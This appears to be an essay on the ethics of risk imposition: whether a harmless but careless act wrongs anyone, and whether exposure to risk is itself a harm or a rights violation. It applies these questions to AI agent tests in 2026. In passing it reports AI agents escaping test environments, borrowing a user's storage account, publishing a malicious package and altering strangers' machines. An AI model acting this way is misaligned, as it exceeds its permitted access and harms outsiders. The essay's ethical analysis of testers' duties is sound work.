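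Hurd (2016) goes further in *The Innocence of Negligence* and denies that negligence is even blameworthy. The law usually treats people as reckless if they are aware of an unjustified risk and negligent if they are not. AISI knew that its connection was open, so it could still be blameworthy if it also appreciated the danger. Anthropic, which thought there was no connection, would be blameless as well as having wronged nobody it didn't harm. Most people who have to judge a test will find that hard to accept, because Anthropic could easily have checked.

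### The doctor and the three drugs

A common objection to all these accounts is that nobody can follow a rule that depends on unknown results. Frank Jackson (1991) made the point with a case about a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which.

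Obviously Jill should prescribe drug A. But an actual-outcome consequentialist has to say that the right act is to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. Jill doesn't know which one that is, but she does know that prescribing drug A is wrong on this theory, because one of the other two would certainly turn out better. If she tried to avoid acting wrongly, she would have to gamble with her patient's life. Jackson concluded that consequentialists should judge acts by their expected outcomes.

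The same case can arise in an AI test. A tester knows that a technician has left one of two fast environments connected to the internet, but not which one. The tester also has a slow machine with no network card, which will give poorer results. The slow machine is the sensible choice, even though the tester knows that one of the fast environments would give better results and endanger nobody.

Defenders of outcome-based accounts usually reply that a theory of what makes acts wrong doesn't also have to tell people how to act, just as a definition of a winning lottery ticket doesn't have to help people buy one. On this view, Jill should use the evidence to decide what to do, and the outcome determines whether what she did was right. Biopolitical Philosophy's short post *The Morality of Risk and Harm* makes a more general version of this reply. People use the word "wrong" to decide how to act,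 to judge what others have done and to settle who must answer for the consequences. The post argues that risk matters when someone is deciding and harm matters once the consequences are known, and that the puzzle about whether risk without harm is wrong comes from asking for one answer to cover both.

The reply does save outcome-based accounts from contradiction, and "wrong" does have several uses. But Biopolitical Philosophy is too quick to say that risk becomes irrelevant once the results are known. AISI still faulted its own judgement of the risk after everyone knew how its tests had ended. The reply also leaves outcome-based accounts of wrongness unable to help decide how tightly to contain the next test, because someone must make that decision before the test starts.

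Jackson's case is even harder for these accounts if Jill does gamble. Suppose she prescribes drug B on a whim and it happens to cure the patient. He is better off than if she had prescribed drug A. Yet if he later found out what she had done, he would be furious, and it seems his anger would be fully justified. Replying that guidance is a separate question doesn't help, because this objection isn't about guidance. Hurd can say that Jill was extremely culpable, but not that Jill wronged the patient.

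### Moral luck

Imagine two institutes that run the same test with the same model, instructions and open connection. In each test an agent sends malicious code to the maintainer of a public software project. The first maintainer reads the code carefully and rejects it. The second is tired, skims the code and accepts it, and thousands of users install it. The second test seems worse, even though both institutes did the same thing.

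Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem *moral luck* in a pair of papers in 1976. Martin and Cushman (2016) distinguish luck in a person's character, in their circumstances, in what caused them to act and in how things turn out. Only the last, *resultant* luck, matters here. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), describe the puzzle as a clash between two attractive ideas. The Control Principle is that people are morally responsible only for what is under their control. The Difference Intuition is that the unlucky person is more to blame than the lucky one, or did something worse.

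Moral luck seems to be a problem for outcome-based accounts. They imply that the second institute wronged thousands of people and the first wronged none of its project's users, though the only difference between the two cases is how tired a stranger was. Hurd can reply that the institutes are equally culpable, since culpability depends on what they controlled, but that only the second did wrong. Everyone agrees that luck decides who needs their computer repaired, so it isn't absurd that luck should also decide who was wronged.

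Williams's observation about blameless accidents may also help explain why the second test seems worse. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander doesn't, and people would think less of him if he didn't feel it. Staff at the second institute will have thousands of users to face and a great deal to put right, even if they acted no worse than the staff at the first.

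The users are a better test of the outcome-based view than the institutes are. Those who installed the code can complain that it infected their computers, and it seems they can also complain that the institute carelessly exposed them to that risk. Users of the first project could truthfully make the second complaint too. Anyone who thinks these users have no complaint must hold that carelessness makes a harm worse but gives nobody a grievance by itself.

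### How people judge lucky and unlucky agents

Both sides appeal to what people ordinarily think about pairs like this, which psychologists have measured. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends who drive home drunk in Massachusetts. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other kills a girl and faces two and a half to 15 years in prison. Cushman suspected that people judge the two equally wrong but still want to punish them differently.

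In his first experiment, 320 people recruited through a website each read eight short stories. In one, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. Versions of the story differed in whether Jenny believed she would burn her partner, whether she wanted to, and whether she did. Half of the participants rated how wrong her behaviour was, and the other half rated how much blame she deserved. Whether harm occurred explained 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings and 22% in blame ratings. The agent's beliefs explained 62% and 50%, respectively. The two kinds of rating differed most when the agent tried to cause harm and failed, because people reduced the blame much more than the wrongness.

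These results suggest that most people don't judge an act's wrongness by its outcome. But the stories aren't much like an AI test. Jenny either thinks she will burn her partner or thinks she won't, and nobody asks whether she should have known better. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most research on outcomes has varied intention and left out negligence.

Kneer and Machery studied negligence directly. One of their stories resembles the case of a tester who doesn't check a connection. A toymaker switches to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead. He believes the problem is over and doesn't have the paint tested. In one version the paint contains lead and three children die, and in the other the paint is fine. Each of 254 Americans recruited online read only one version, and those who read about the deaths judged the toymaker more harshly. The effect was fairly small for judgments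 of wrongness (0.36 standard deviations) but large for judgments of punishment (1.07).

The pattern changed when people read both versions and rated the two toymakers one after the other. The researchers ran the same comparison with a story about a parent who leaves a two-year-old alone near a full bath for five minutes. The table gives the share of participants who rated the lucky and unlucky agents exactly the same.

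| | Wrongness | Blame | Permissibility | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath (95 people) | 89% | 87% | 96% | 64% |
| Toymaker (320 people) | 89% | 83% | 90% | 55% |

Most people drop the Difference Intuition about wrongness and blame once they compare the two cases, though many still want to punish the unlucky agent more. To find out why outcomes matter to people who see only one case, Kneer and Machery gave 566 people one version of the bath story and asked about the parent's state of mind. The ending made no significant difference to what people thought the parent had known or believed, but it did change how likely they thought an accident had been. Their average estimate was 59% when the child drowned and 47% when he was fine. People who read about the drowning were also more inclined to say that the parent should have foreseen it. Kneer and Machery attribute this to hindsight bias,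 the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

On a more charitable reading, which they also discuss, it may be reasonable to raise one's estimate of the risk after an accident, because an accident is some evidence that one was likely. But negligence depends on how likely harm was given the evidence available at the time, and both parents had the same evidence.

Later work has mostly refined this account. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) followed up with ten preregistered experiments on outcomes and hindsight. A review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, concludes that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on the agent's state of mind, while outcomes matter more for blame and most of all for punishment. When someone causes harm by accident, people judge them more harshly partly because they infer that the person should have been more careful. Some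 of the effect remains after researchers account for this inference, especially in judgements about punishment. The evidence on blame is less consistent than the evidence on wrongness, possibly because people answer differently when asked how much "blame" someone deserves than when asked whether they are "blameworthy".

People may blame someone for being mistaken even when no harm follows. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes a study by the psychologist Liane Young about a father, Mitch, who reasonably believes that his son will stay out of the bath. People blamed Mitch more when the boy got in and played happily than when he stayed out. If people judge testers the same way, they will blame a company that wrongly believed its test environment was closed more than one that was right, even if neither test harmed anybody.

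These experiments cannot show which judgement is correct, since most people could be mistaken about wrongness. They do weaken one argument for outcome-based accounts. If the main reason to think the harmless test was less wrong is that it seems so, that reason is weak when the impression disappears once people consider both tests together. The experiments do less damage to Hurd's view. Participants rated how wrong the parent's behaviour was, in the ordinary sense of the word that she sets aside, but were not asked whether the parent had wronged the child. Someone could think that both parents behaved equally badly but that only one of the children was wronged.

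The studies have limits even as evidence of what people think. Kneer and Machery used only two stories, recruited only Americans, and always put the bad ending first in the paired comparisons. Some participants may have given matching answers to look consistent. It is also unclear which group's estimate, 59% or 47%, was further from the truth, because nobody made an estimate without knowing the ending.

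When an AI test ends without harm, the good outcome may make the risk look smaller than it was, whereas the usual concern is that a bad outcome makes a risk look larger. Following Kneer and Machery's paired design, someone judging the test could correct for this by describing the same test with a bad outcome and judging the two together.

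## Is exposure to risk already a harm?

Hurd's argument that a harmless test wrongs nobody assumes that people lose nothing from a risk that never hurts them and that they never hear about. Several philosophers and legal theorists deny this. They think being at risk is itself a way of being worse off, so a test that endangered outsiders harmed them even if no agent went near them. If they are right, a careless tester can't use Hurd's argument as a defense.

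Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, concludes that risk is not a harm, though it would be convenient for moral theory if it were. As Bowen points out, many philosophers think that harm determines what the state may forbid and how much force people may use to defend someone. Bowen also discusses the case of the sleeping housemate. If the risk from the revolver harmed the housemate, it would be easy to explain why the police may stop the woman holding it.

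To see what each argument implies for an AI test, imagine a dental clinic whose booking server was online during the invented test of 1,000 runs. An agent could have found the server and broken into it, but none did, and nobody at the clinic will ever hear about the test. The clinic had a 1 in 10 million chance of losing $200,000.

In 2021 the philosopher Kritika Maheshwari separated two claims about how risk is harmful. The *contingent* claim is that a risk harms people through its effects, such as fear or the trouble of getting out of the way. The *constitutive* claim is that being at risk is itself a way of being worse off, whatever it leads to. Maheshwari accepts the contingent claim, but only for a narrow range of cases. Many people at risk feel no such effects, and even when someone is afraid, the risk may not be the reason. In one of her examples, a reckless driver has a one in a thousand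 chance of hitting a pedestrian, who is terrified because he thinks the chance is one in two. His terror may come from his mistake rather than from the risk. Similarly, a clinic that read about a test and spent a week searching its logs would lose the week even if its server had been unreachable throughout. The clinic in the example knows nothing about the test, so only the constitutive claim could show that the test harmed it.

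### An interest in not being at risk

The most direct argument for the constitutive claim comes from Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*. She imagines a pilot who neglects to repair an engine and flies a planeload of passengers anyway. Suppose the plane lands safely. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To harm people is to set back their legitimate interests, and people have an interest in getting what they want.
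2. Passengers want to fly in a sound plane, because people who fly in defective planes die more often.
3. The pilot put them in a defective plane, which frustrated that preference and made them worse off.
4. The safe landing doesn't change the fact that they were worse off during the flight.

The people who run the clinic would presumably prefer that no attack agent could reach their server, so by the same reasoning the test harmed the clinic.

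Bowen objects that people want to avoid risk only for the sake of something else. He borrows an example about Dan, who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes skiing. Getting the snow he wanted did him no good, because he wanted it only as a means. Likewise, people lose nothing by missing out on a means if they still get what they wanted it for. The clinic wanted to be out of the agents' reach so that it could keep its records and its money, and it kept them.

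The legal philosopher Stephen Perry made a similar point about interests. As Placani reports, he distinguishes core interests, such as life, health and some kinds of property, from interests that people have only because of these. The interest in not being put at risk is of the second kind, and Perry thinks only setbacks to core interests are harms.

Somebody might want to avoid risk for its own sake. Bowen describes a person who wouldn't mind being injured, because she would be fully compensated, and isn't anxious about it, but still objects to being at risk. He finds this desire very odd. If some people do have it, Finkelstein's argument may show that risks harm them. But then the risk from the revolver would harm a housemate who has this unusual desire but not one who simply doesn't want to be shot. The woman with the revolver surely did something just as serious in either case.

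Maheshwari adds that a newborn on the defective plane has no preferences about risk, although the pilot endangered the baby as much as everyone else on board. She also worries that if people want to be free of all risk, nearly every action will harm someone, because it puts others at some slight risk.

Another common objection is less successful. People sometimes want things that are bad for them because they don't know the facts, so one might count only what they would want if fully informed. Oberdiek argues that fully informed passengers would know that the plane would land safely and would have no reason to object to the engine. Bowen replies that people can know everything about the engine before take-off without knowing how the flight will end. Zhou has since defended the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs* (2024), while conceding that it is "widely unpopular".

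### Which options did the clinic lose?

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, does without preferences and appeals to autonomy, a person's ability to shape their own life. He takes his idea of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The argument has four steps:

1. People are autonomous only if they have enough acceptable options to choose from.
2. An option can become unacceptable without anyone noticing. If someone lays a trap on a path, walking safely along it is no longer an option, even for people who never go that way.
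3. Putting people at risk is like laying traps for them, because it makes some of their safe options unsafe.
4. Losing options sets back a person's interest in autonomy. So risk can be a harm, though a "nonmaterial" one.

The closest thing to a trap in the 2026 incidents was the malicious package on PyPI. For about an hour, anyone who installed it would have run hostile code. But the option this closed off was hardly valuable, because there was nothing to install under that name until the model published the package.

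It is harder to say what the clinic lost. Keeping its booking server online was very slightly more dangerous than usual that day, but the clinic could still take bookings, change its software or disconnect. Strangers probe servers on the public internet all the time, so the test didn't turn a safe option into an unsafe one. Oberdiek concedes that some risks are too remote to matter. He says a trap in a distant forest doesn't affect the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city. A 1 in 10 million risk seems similarly remote. His case is much stronger for the company that shared the fictional target's name, because operating under that name was dangerous during those runs.

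In *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a Jotwell review of Oberdiek's article, Anthony Sebok doubts that even a serious risk takes options away. Often it only makes a bad result more likely. A person who escapes the danger has all the same options afterward as before, so it is hard to see how their autonomy has changed.

Oberdiek could answer that a loss can be temporary. If someone locks you in your bedroom overnight and unlocks the door before you wake, you still couldn't have left at three in the morning. Bowen has a similar case in which a person chooses one of two doors, unaware that somebody has locked the other. On Raz's view, the locked door makes the choice less autonomous. Bowen argues that the revolver case is different because the housemate is asleep and isn't choosing anything. The woman with the revolver risks taking away all the housemate's future choices, but she takes none of them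 away, and the housemate is just as free the next day.

The same distinction applies to tests. If an agent had locked the clinic's staff out of the booking system overnight, while nobody was using it, the clinic would have lost an option, like the person with two doors. If the agent could have locked them out but didn't, the clinic lost no option.

Maheshwari objects that Oberdiek's account doesn't seem to distinguish large risks from small ones. Oberdiek says the possibility of harm is what matters for autonomy. A trap outside your front door might work one time in two or one time in 200, but harm is possible either way, so both traps seem to set back your autonomy equally. That can't be right, and it would be useless to someone judging a test, who needs to treat a large exposure as worse than a small one. The obvious repair is to say that an option becomes less acceptable as it becomes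 more dangerous, but then a 1 in 10 million risk leaves an option practically as good as it was before.

### Treating people as targets

Placani thinks that risks sometimes limit people's options, but that this isn't what makes trying to kill someone wrong. A person who survives a shooting might say that one step to the left would have been fatal, but would hardly say that the worst thing about it was losing the option of stepping to the left. Shooting at someone in a coma is just as bad, although that person has no options to lose.

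Her own argument is based on dignity. People have a basic interest in being treated as moral equals. Someone who puts a person in danger in order to harm them treats that person as a target, which immediately sets back that interest. A person who is shot at is therefore worse off even if the bullet misses and they never find out.

Placani limits her argument to risks that people impose without consent and with the aim of causing harm, and no tester in 2026 had that aim. She allows that some reckless and negligent risks might also damage dignity, but doesn't say which. A defender of outsiders could try to extend her argument to a clinic's patients, who have dignity even if the clinic doesn't. A tester who won't take a few minutes to check a connection seems to treat their medical records as not worth the trouble.

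That complaint is reasonable, but it is about disregard, not risk. Rowe shows this with a case in which Beth has accidentally loaded a revolver with a blank. She insults Adam's dignity just as much as if the bullet were real, although there is no chance of her shooting him. Similarly, if two testers both fail to check their connections and one connection happens to be closed, they show the same disregard for the clinic's patients, but only the tester with the open connection puts the patients' records at risk. If disregard is a harm, both testers caused it, regardless of whether their connection was open.

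Bowen has two further objections. First, he thinks Placani gets the explanation backwards. Endangering people is disrespectful because we already have a duty to them not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain the duty. Second, her argument makes risk harmful only when it is unjustified, but other harms are still harms when they are justified. If you break an attacker's arm in justified self-defence, you still harm the attacker.

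### Can a probability set anyone back?

Perry's doubt is more basic and concerns what a probability is. Writers who think risk is a harm usually treat it as a frequency, so they face the reference-class problem. Perry argues that, for moral purposes, we can find out what risk one person imposed on another only by deciding what the first person ought to have known, and that this is a moral question. An ordinary injury, such as a broken leg, exists regardless of what anyone ought to have known.

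Maheshwari uses the reference-class problem against Finkelstein. Suppose 50% of people who fly in defective planes die, and 5% of people who fly on Thursdays die. A passenger on a defective plane on a Thursday belongs to both groups. If she wants not to face a 50% risk, the pilot frustrates her desire when she is classed with people on defective planes but satisfies it when she is classed with people flying on Thursdays, so the same flight both harms her and doesn't. The same problem arises for the clinic. It is one of a million organisations with an equal share of the risk, but it may also be one of a few hundred with the same outdated booking software, and an agent might be much more likely to attack those.

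Adler (2003) concluded in *Risk, Death and Harm* that if liability requires harm, exposing people to risk, understood as a frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime.

Rowe argues that risk can't be a harm on any understanding of probability. Rowe first considers probability as a person's estimate. Such an estimate exists only in that person's mind, so Beth's estimate of a risk to Adam does nothing to him. Rowe says this holds even if the interest at stake is as abstract as having enough options, because an estimate can't remove an option the way a real trap can.

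Suppose instead that probability is a feature of the world. Rowe imagines that Beth has connected a gun to a lottery machine with 20 balls. The gun is pointing at Adam, who knows nothing about it, and will fire if ball 13 comes out. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so at some particular time. That can only be while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before Beth switches the machine on and no chance involved once a ball comes out. But suppose a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, can tell that ball 13 won't come out. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls do Adam no harm.

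In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), Stefánsson replied that Rowe had overlooked a better account of probability. On this account, the objective probability of an event is how strongly an ideal reasoner would expect it, given all the relevant facts that can be known. No such reasoner needs to exist. The facts determine the probability, just as they determine the temperature, and heat can make running unsafe for Beth whether or not she has seen a thermometer. Stefánsson argues that an undiagnosed heart condition likewise sets back her interest in safety, even if it never causes a heart attack. He therefore thinks the lottery machine starts to harm Adam as soon as Beth switches it on. If someone could predict with certainty that ball 13 won't come out, then its probability was zero all along, so Adam was never at risk and the example can't show that risks are harmless.

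This is a good answer to Rowe, but it makes the amount of risk depend on how much can be known. Language models usually pick their words using computer-generated random numbers. Someone who knew those numbers, the software and everything the network would send back could in principle predict what an agent would do. If that counts as possible knowledge, the clinic's risk was zero, and so was the risk to every other organisation the agents left alone. Stefánsson could limit the ideal reasoner to what people could actually find out. The clinic would then have been at risk, but its risk would look much more like a well-informed person's estimate, which Rowe has argued can't harm anyone.

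The heart condition example is also persuasive partly because something is wrong with Beth's heart. The test left no new fault in the clinic. The owner of the machine whose settings Claude Opus 4.6 changed is more like Beth, since the weakness remained after the agent had gone.

### Adding up the harm

Bowen also gives an argument that applies to every version of the view. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% risk of electrocution and another to a 25% risk, and both get the same shock. If risk is a harm, a bigger risk is presumably a bigger harm, so the first person has suffered more harm overall. But it seems obvious that they have suffered equal harm.

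The difficulty is easier to see with money. Suppose a test gives the company that shares the target's name a 1 in 10 chance of losing $200,000, while the clinic's chance of the same loss is still 1 in 10 million. If we measure the harm of a risk by the expected loss, the company's risk is a harm of $20,000 and the clinic's is a harm of two cents. If agents then hit both, the company's total harm is $220,000 and the clinic's is $200,000.02, although each has lost $200,000.

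Finkelstein and Placani reply that when a risk comes true, the resulting harm absorbs the harm of the risk. Placani compares it to a seed that becomes part of the plant. On this view, the company and the clinic would each have suffered $200,000 of harm. But Bowen points out that the attack itself would still have harmed them by different amounts. If no agent had attacked them, the risk would still have left the company $20,000 worse off and the clinic two cents worse off. So the attack made the company only $180,000 worse off, and the clinic almost the full $200,000, though it did the same thing to both. Bowen also sees no good reason why the harm of a risk should disappear when the risk comes true.

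A similar problem arises across a whole population. In the invented test, each of a million organisations faces an expected loss of two cents. If these expected losses are harms, the test is certain to cause $20,000 of harm. The expected loss from actual attacks is also $20,000, so a tester who counts both will put the expected cost to outsiders at $40,000. Absorption barely lowers this total, since it removes only two cents for each organisation that an agent hits. The tester should then take a precaution that costs $30,000 and removes the danger completely, but should skip it if only the expected loss from attacks counts. Yet the $20,000 for risk looks like the expected loss from attacks counted again, since none of the million organisations could find two cents missing from its accounts.

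A defender could avoid this by ignoring very small risks. Placani counts only non-trivial increases in the chance of harm, and thinks what is trivial depends on how severe the harm would be and partly on what a community regards as significant. Two cents is trivial by any sensible standard. But a threshold that removes the double counting also removes the clinic's claim to have been harmed. The view would then apply mainly to outsiders in particular danger, such as the company with the unlucky name. A one in ten chance of losing $200,000 is not trivial, but the arguments of Bowen and Rowe apply to large risks as well as small ones.

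Sebok, who is sympathetic to Oberdiek's project, mentions some legal support for it. More and more jurisdictions allow patients to sue for "loss of a chance" when a doctor's negligence has reduced their prospects of recovery. But these patients have usually died or got worse, and the difficulty is proving that the negligence made the difference. The cases show that courts sometimes award damages for a reduced chance of recovery, but not that a patient who recovered fully has lost anything.

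Neither Rowe nor Bowen thinks this excuses people who endanger others, although Rowe thinks it makes their actions less wrong. Bowen thinks the woman with the revolver did not harm her housemate but did violate her rights, because she could so easily have killed her.

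## Is there a right not to be put at risk?

If the housemate had only a right not to be harmed, the woman with the revolver respected it, so it is not obvious which right she could have violated. In *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, Bowen examines a range of cases like this, where one person seems to violate another's right against harm without harming them.

The simplest suggestion is that people also have a right not to be put at risk of harm. Philosophers call this the Risk Thesis. If it is true, the invented test of 1,000 runs infringed the dental clinic's right even though no agent reached its server, and nobody has to show that the clinic ended up worse off.

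*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) gives some reasons to think that a right is at stake in the revolver case. No amount of pleasure could justify pulling the trigger. The housemate, or anyone else present, could use force to prevent it, and the state could punish the woman afterwards. Merely bad behaviour is different. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy, 1997) points out that people often ought not to be impolite, but nobody may use force to stop them.

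### Thomson's doubts and the paralysis problem

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed what she called pure risks in her 1986 essay "Imposing Risks", and argued against the Risk Thesis in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). A driver passing a pedestrian might expose her to a one in ten million chance of dying. The Risk Thesis implies that the driver has infringed her right, and Thomson thought a theory of rights would do better to avoid that conclusion. McCarthy tentatively reads her as thinking that a theory of rights doesn't have to explain what is wrong with imposing risks.

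In the earlier essay, Thomson also cautiously suggested that it is hard to see what is wrong with judging acts by their actual consequences. According to a Jotwell review of his book on risk, Oberdiek rejects this view because moral rules are supposed to guide people. Jill's three drugs raised the same difficulty. If Thomson was right on both points, the clinic has nothing to complain about.

Her example of the driver illustrates a general difficulty called the paralysis problem. Planes can fall on people, and even making toast could start a fire that kills the neighbours, though Smith puts the chance at no more than one in billions. If every risk infringes a right, and infringing a right is always wrong, then nobody may drive, fly or make toast.

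The problem remains even if we stop talking about rights. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, recalls that the philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a version of it in 1991 against anyone who believes in a rule against harming people. The rule must also forbid some risks, or it would permit Russian roulette, but then it is hard to explain why it doesn't forbid all of them.

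A right not to be put at any risk would paralyse AI testers as much as anyone else. Testing would have to stop, because even a test in an isolated environment carries some risk, as OpenAI's agents showed when they got out of one. The right would also forbid releasing an untested model.

### Drawing a line

Thomson also rejected an obvious answer, that people have a right only against high risks. On that view, the revolver would infringe the right and the toaster would not.

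McCarthy's main objection uses a case he adapts from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie. A man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour will face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a risk of one in a million. If the line between high and low risks falls between those figures, only using the pond infringes a right. But using the river is much worse, because if the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that it kills at least one person.

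McKerlie concluded that theories of rights cannot deal with risk. According to Stockholm University's summary of his argument, he thought only group rights could solve the problem, and these conflict with the idea that moral rights belong to individuals.

AI tests resemble the river. If testers ran the invented test a hundred times, they would almost certainly hit somebody, but each organisation's own risk would stay small. Suppose a tester must connect its agents either to one small firm's network or to the whole internet. If only high risks infringe rights, the tester has a reason to choose the internet, because the risk to each outsider would be too low to infringe anyone's rights, even though containment is meant to limit how many outsiders are exposed.

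The tester could also get below the threshold by counting each run separately, which lowers the clinic's risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, objects more generally to making permissibility depend on the size of the risk that an individual agent imposes. Under a threshold, outsiders in particular danger, such as the company that shared the fictional target's name, do have a complaint, but the clinic does not.

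### A right that is easy to outweigh

McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes a right and denies that infringing a right is always wrong. He takes the idea from Thomson. Suppose your neighbour suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to save her life. You have plenty of it at home, but you are away on holiday. She may take it without asking. It is still your drug, though, which is why she owes you for it when you get back. She infringed your right and did nothing wrong. (Some philosophers say that a person *violates* a right only when they infringe it without sufficient justification.)

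Treating rights as absolute causes problems under uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that when it is uncertain whether absolute duties apply, they are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

On McCarthy's account, infringing a right is permissible, roughly, if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. The burden of a risk is the expected harm, so a one in ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as the certainty of a one-unit harm. Everyday risks need very little good to justify them. Speeding doesn't normally produce enough, but it might if the passenger is critically injured. Exposing somebody to high levels of radiation is so great a burden that normally no amount of good would justify it. The man with the chemical infringes a million rights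 if he uses the river, and McCarthy thinks they combine into a stronger objection than the neighbour's, although he admits that nobody has a good theory of how rights add up.

This can require more of a tester than weighing costs against benefits does. In the invented test, a tester who only compares the totals will skip a $30,000 precaution that would prevent an expected loss of $20,000. McCarthy says the good probably has to be much greater than the burden, but gives no figure. If it had to be at least twice as great, skipping the precaution would have to save at least $40,000. It saves only $30,000, so the tester would have to pay for the precaution.

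The clinic's own complaint is small, because its burden comes to two cents. Critics call this the cheapening of rights. Smith finds it jarring to think that a person's rights could count for so little that wanting toast outweighs them. McCarthy suspects that this reaction is left over from the belief that rights are absolute. He also thinks people take very small risks to very large numbers of people too lightly. His answer seems reasonable for AI tests, because a two-cent complaint is about the right size for the clinic and 999,999 other organisations each have one too.

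A more awkward feature of the account is that it doesn't matter who benefits. Outsiders bear the risk of a test and the tester gets most of the benefit, but on McCarthy's scale this counts the same as a risk people run for their own sake. He considers also requiring that at least one person gain more than the right-holder stands to lose. Any tester could easily meet that condition, since one researcher would only have to learn something worth more than two cents.

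The account also has trouble with very safe Russian roulette. A man goes for a drive every Sunday for pleasure and exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one in a million risk of death. He would get equal pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. The risk to Jones and the pleasure to the man are the same in both cases, but only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy attributes the difference to the man's intending to endanger Jones when he plays roulette but only foreseeing the danger when he drives.

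Smith doesn't think intentions make that much difference. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him a slice of toast to play this kind of roulette on his neighbour. He only wants the toast, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill. Now suppose another man uses his toaster solely to put his neighbour at some tiny risk. He is malicious, but the neighbour isn't entitled to break his fingers to stop him.

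### Harm that would need no explanation

Smith proposes a different way of measuring risk. He calls an outcome *normal* if it needs no special explanation beyond the act itself. If Jones died in the roulette game, his death would need no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If he died because his neighbour made toast, there would have to be a further explanation, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak, or nobody being awake to put out the fire. Smith thinks people have a right that others not act in ways that would make harm to them a fairly normal outcome. On this view, roulette infringes the right however many chambers there are, but making toast doesn't.

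Spreading the danger across a group no longer helps, because if it would be normal for somebody in the group to suffer harm, it must be normal for some particular member to suffer it. If everyone is equally exposed, it is normal for each of them to suffer harm.

On this view, containment matters because it makes harm abnormal. If an agent broke into the clinic's server from a sealed environment, people would want to know how it got out, but they would need no explanation if the tester had connected the environment to the internet. An attack on a stranger by a model with safety training might still be puzzling, and it evidently surprised AISI, but it could hardly surprise a tester after the summer of 2026. So the clinic has a right against an uncontained hacking test, even though its chance of being hit is tiny.

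The verdict on Anthropic is less clear. Harm would have been fairly normal if its act was running attack agents on an open connection, but would have needed a misconfiguration to explain it if the act was running them in an environment it believed was closed. Smith acknowledges that the result can depend on how much the description of the act includes. He also gives only a speculative reason for believing in the right, that people are not fully responsible for harm that results from factors outside their awareness and control. He still wants to give probability some role, and allows that people could also have a right against highly probable harms.

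### Exchanging risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed another way out of paralysis in 2003. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when something overrides it. In the case of driving, the right is overridden by an exchange in which people may expose each other to the risks of their driving. More generally, Hansson thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People who never drive, for example, still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

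AI testing involves no exchange like the one between drivers, because the dental clinic has no attack agents and no wish to use any against OpenAI. A tester would have to rely on the wider system and argue that the clinic benefits from the tests. The clinic may well benefit if a test reveals that a model can break into booking servers and the developer adds safeguards before criminals can use the model. AISI can make this argument more easily than a company whose tests also help it sell a product.

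But the argument covers only the part of the risk that produces the benefit. Testers learn nothing from leaving a connection unchecked, so the clinic would be better off under a system in which they check. The risks and benefits also have to be shared fairly. The company with the unlucky name benefited no more from Anthropic's tests than any other company did, and it lost data. A well-contained test might satisfy Hansson's condition, but it is hard to see how the tests that went wrong in 2026 could.

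### A right to reasonable precautions

Steel describes but does not defend a view on which there are two kinds of rights. Some, such as the right to decide who uses your bed, are fact-relative, so a reasonable mistake is no defence. Others require only that people take reasonable precautions, and what is reasonable depends partly on the evidence they have. Ripstein similarly distinguishes wrongs of using what belongs to someone else from wrongs of harming them.

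This view fits the different kinds of outsiders in the 2026 incidents. The user whose storage account OpenAI's agents borrowed has a complaint no matter how careful OpenAI was, while the clinic has one only if the tester was careless. The view also avoids the problem of paralysis, because a careful driver gives everyone on the road what they have a right to. It doesn't matter, on this view, that testers expose outsiders to risk and outsiders don't expose testers to risk in return.

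Whether a harmless test wrongs outsiders depends on whether carelessness alone breaches the right. Steel notes that nearly everyone agrees people may be liable when they invade someone's interests because they failed to take precautions. Hurd could accept that and still say that failing to take precautions wrongs nobody when no such invasion follows.

The case for going further is that people can claim precautions in advance. Suppose the clinic's owner hears on Monday that a tester plans to run attack agents on Tuesday and hasn't checked the connection. She can demand a check, and it would be absurd for the tester to reply that she has no standing until an agent deletes something. If the tester owes her the check and runs the test without it, she doesn't get what she was owed, whatever the agents then do. Hurd might say that the owner is only trying to prevent a future wrong, but her demand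 seems just as proper if, unknown to everyone, no agent was ever going to find her server.

Oddly, on this view a tester who skips the check breaches the right even if the connection happens to be closed and nobody was in danger. Anyone who finds this hard to accept could add the condition that the outsider was actually exposed to risk. That condition would make no difference in the 2026 incidents, because the agents did get online.

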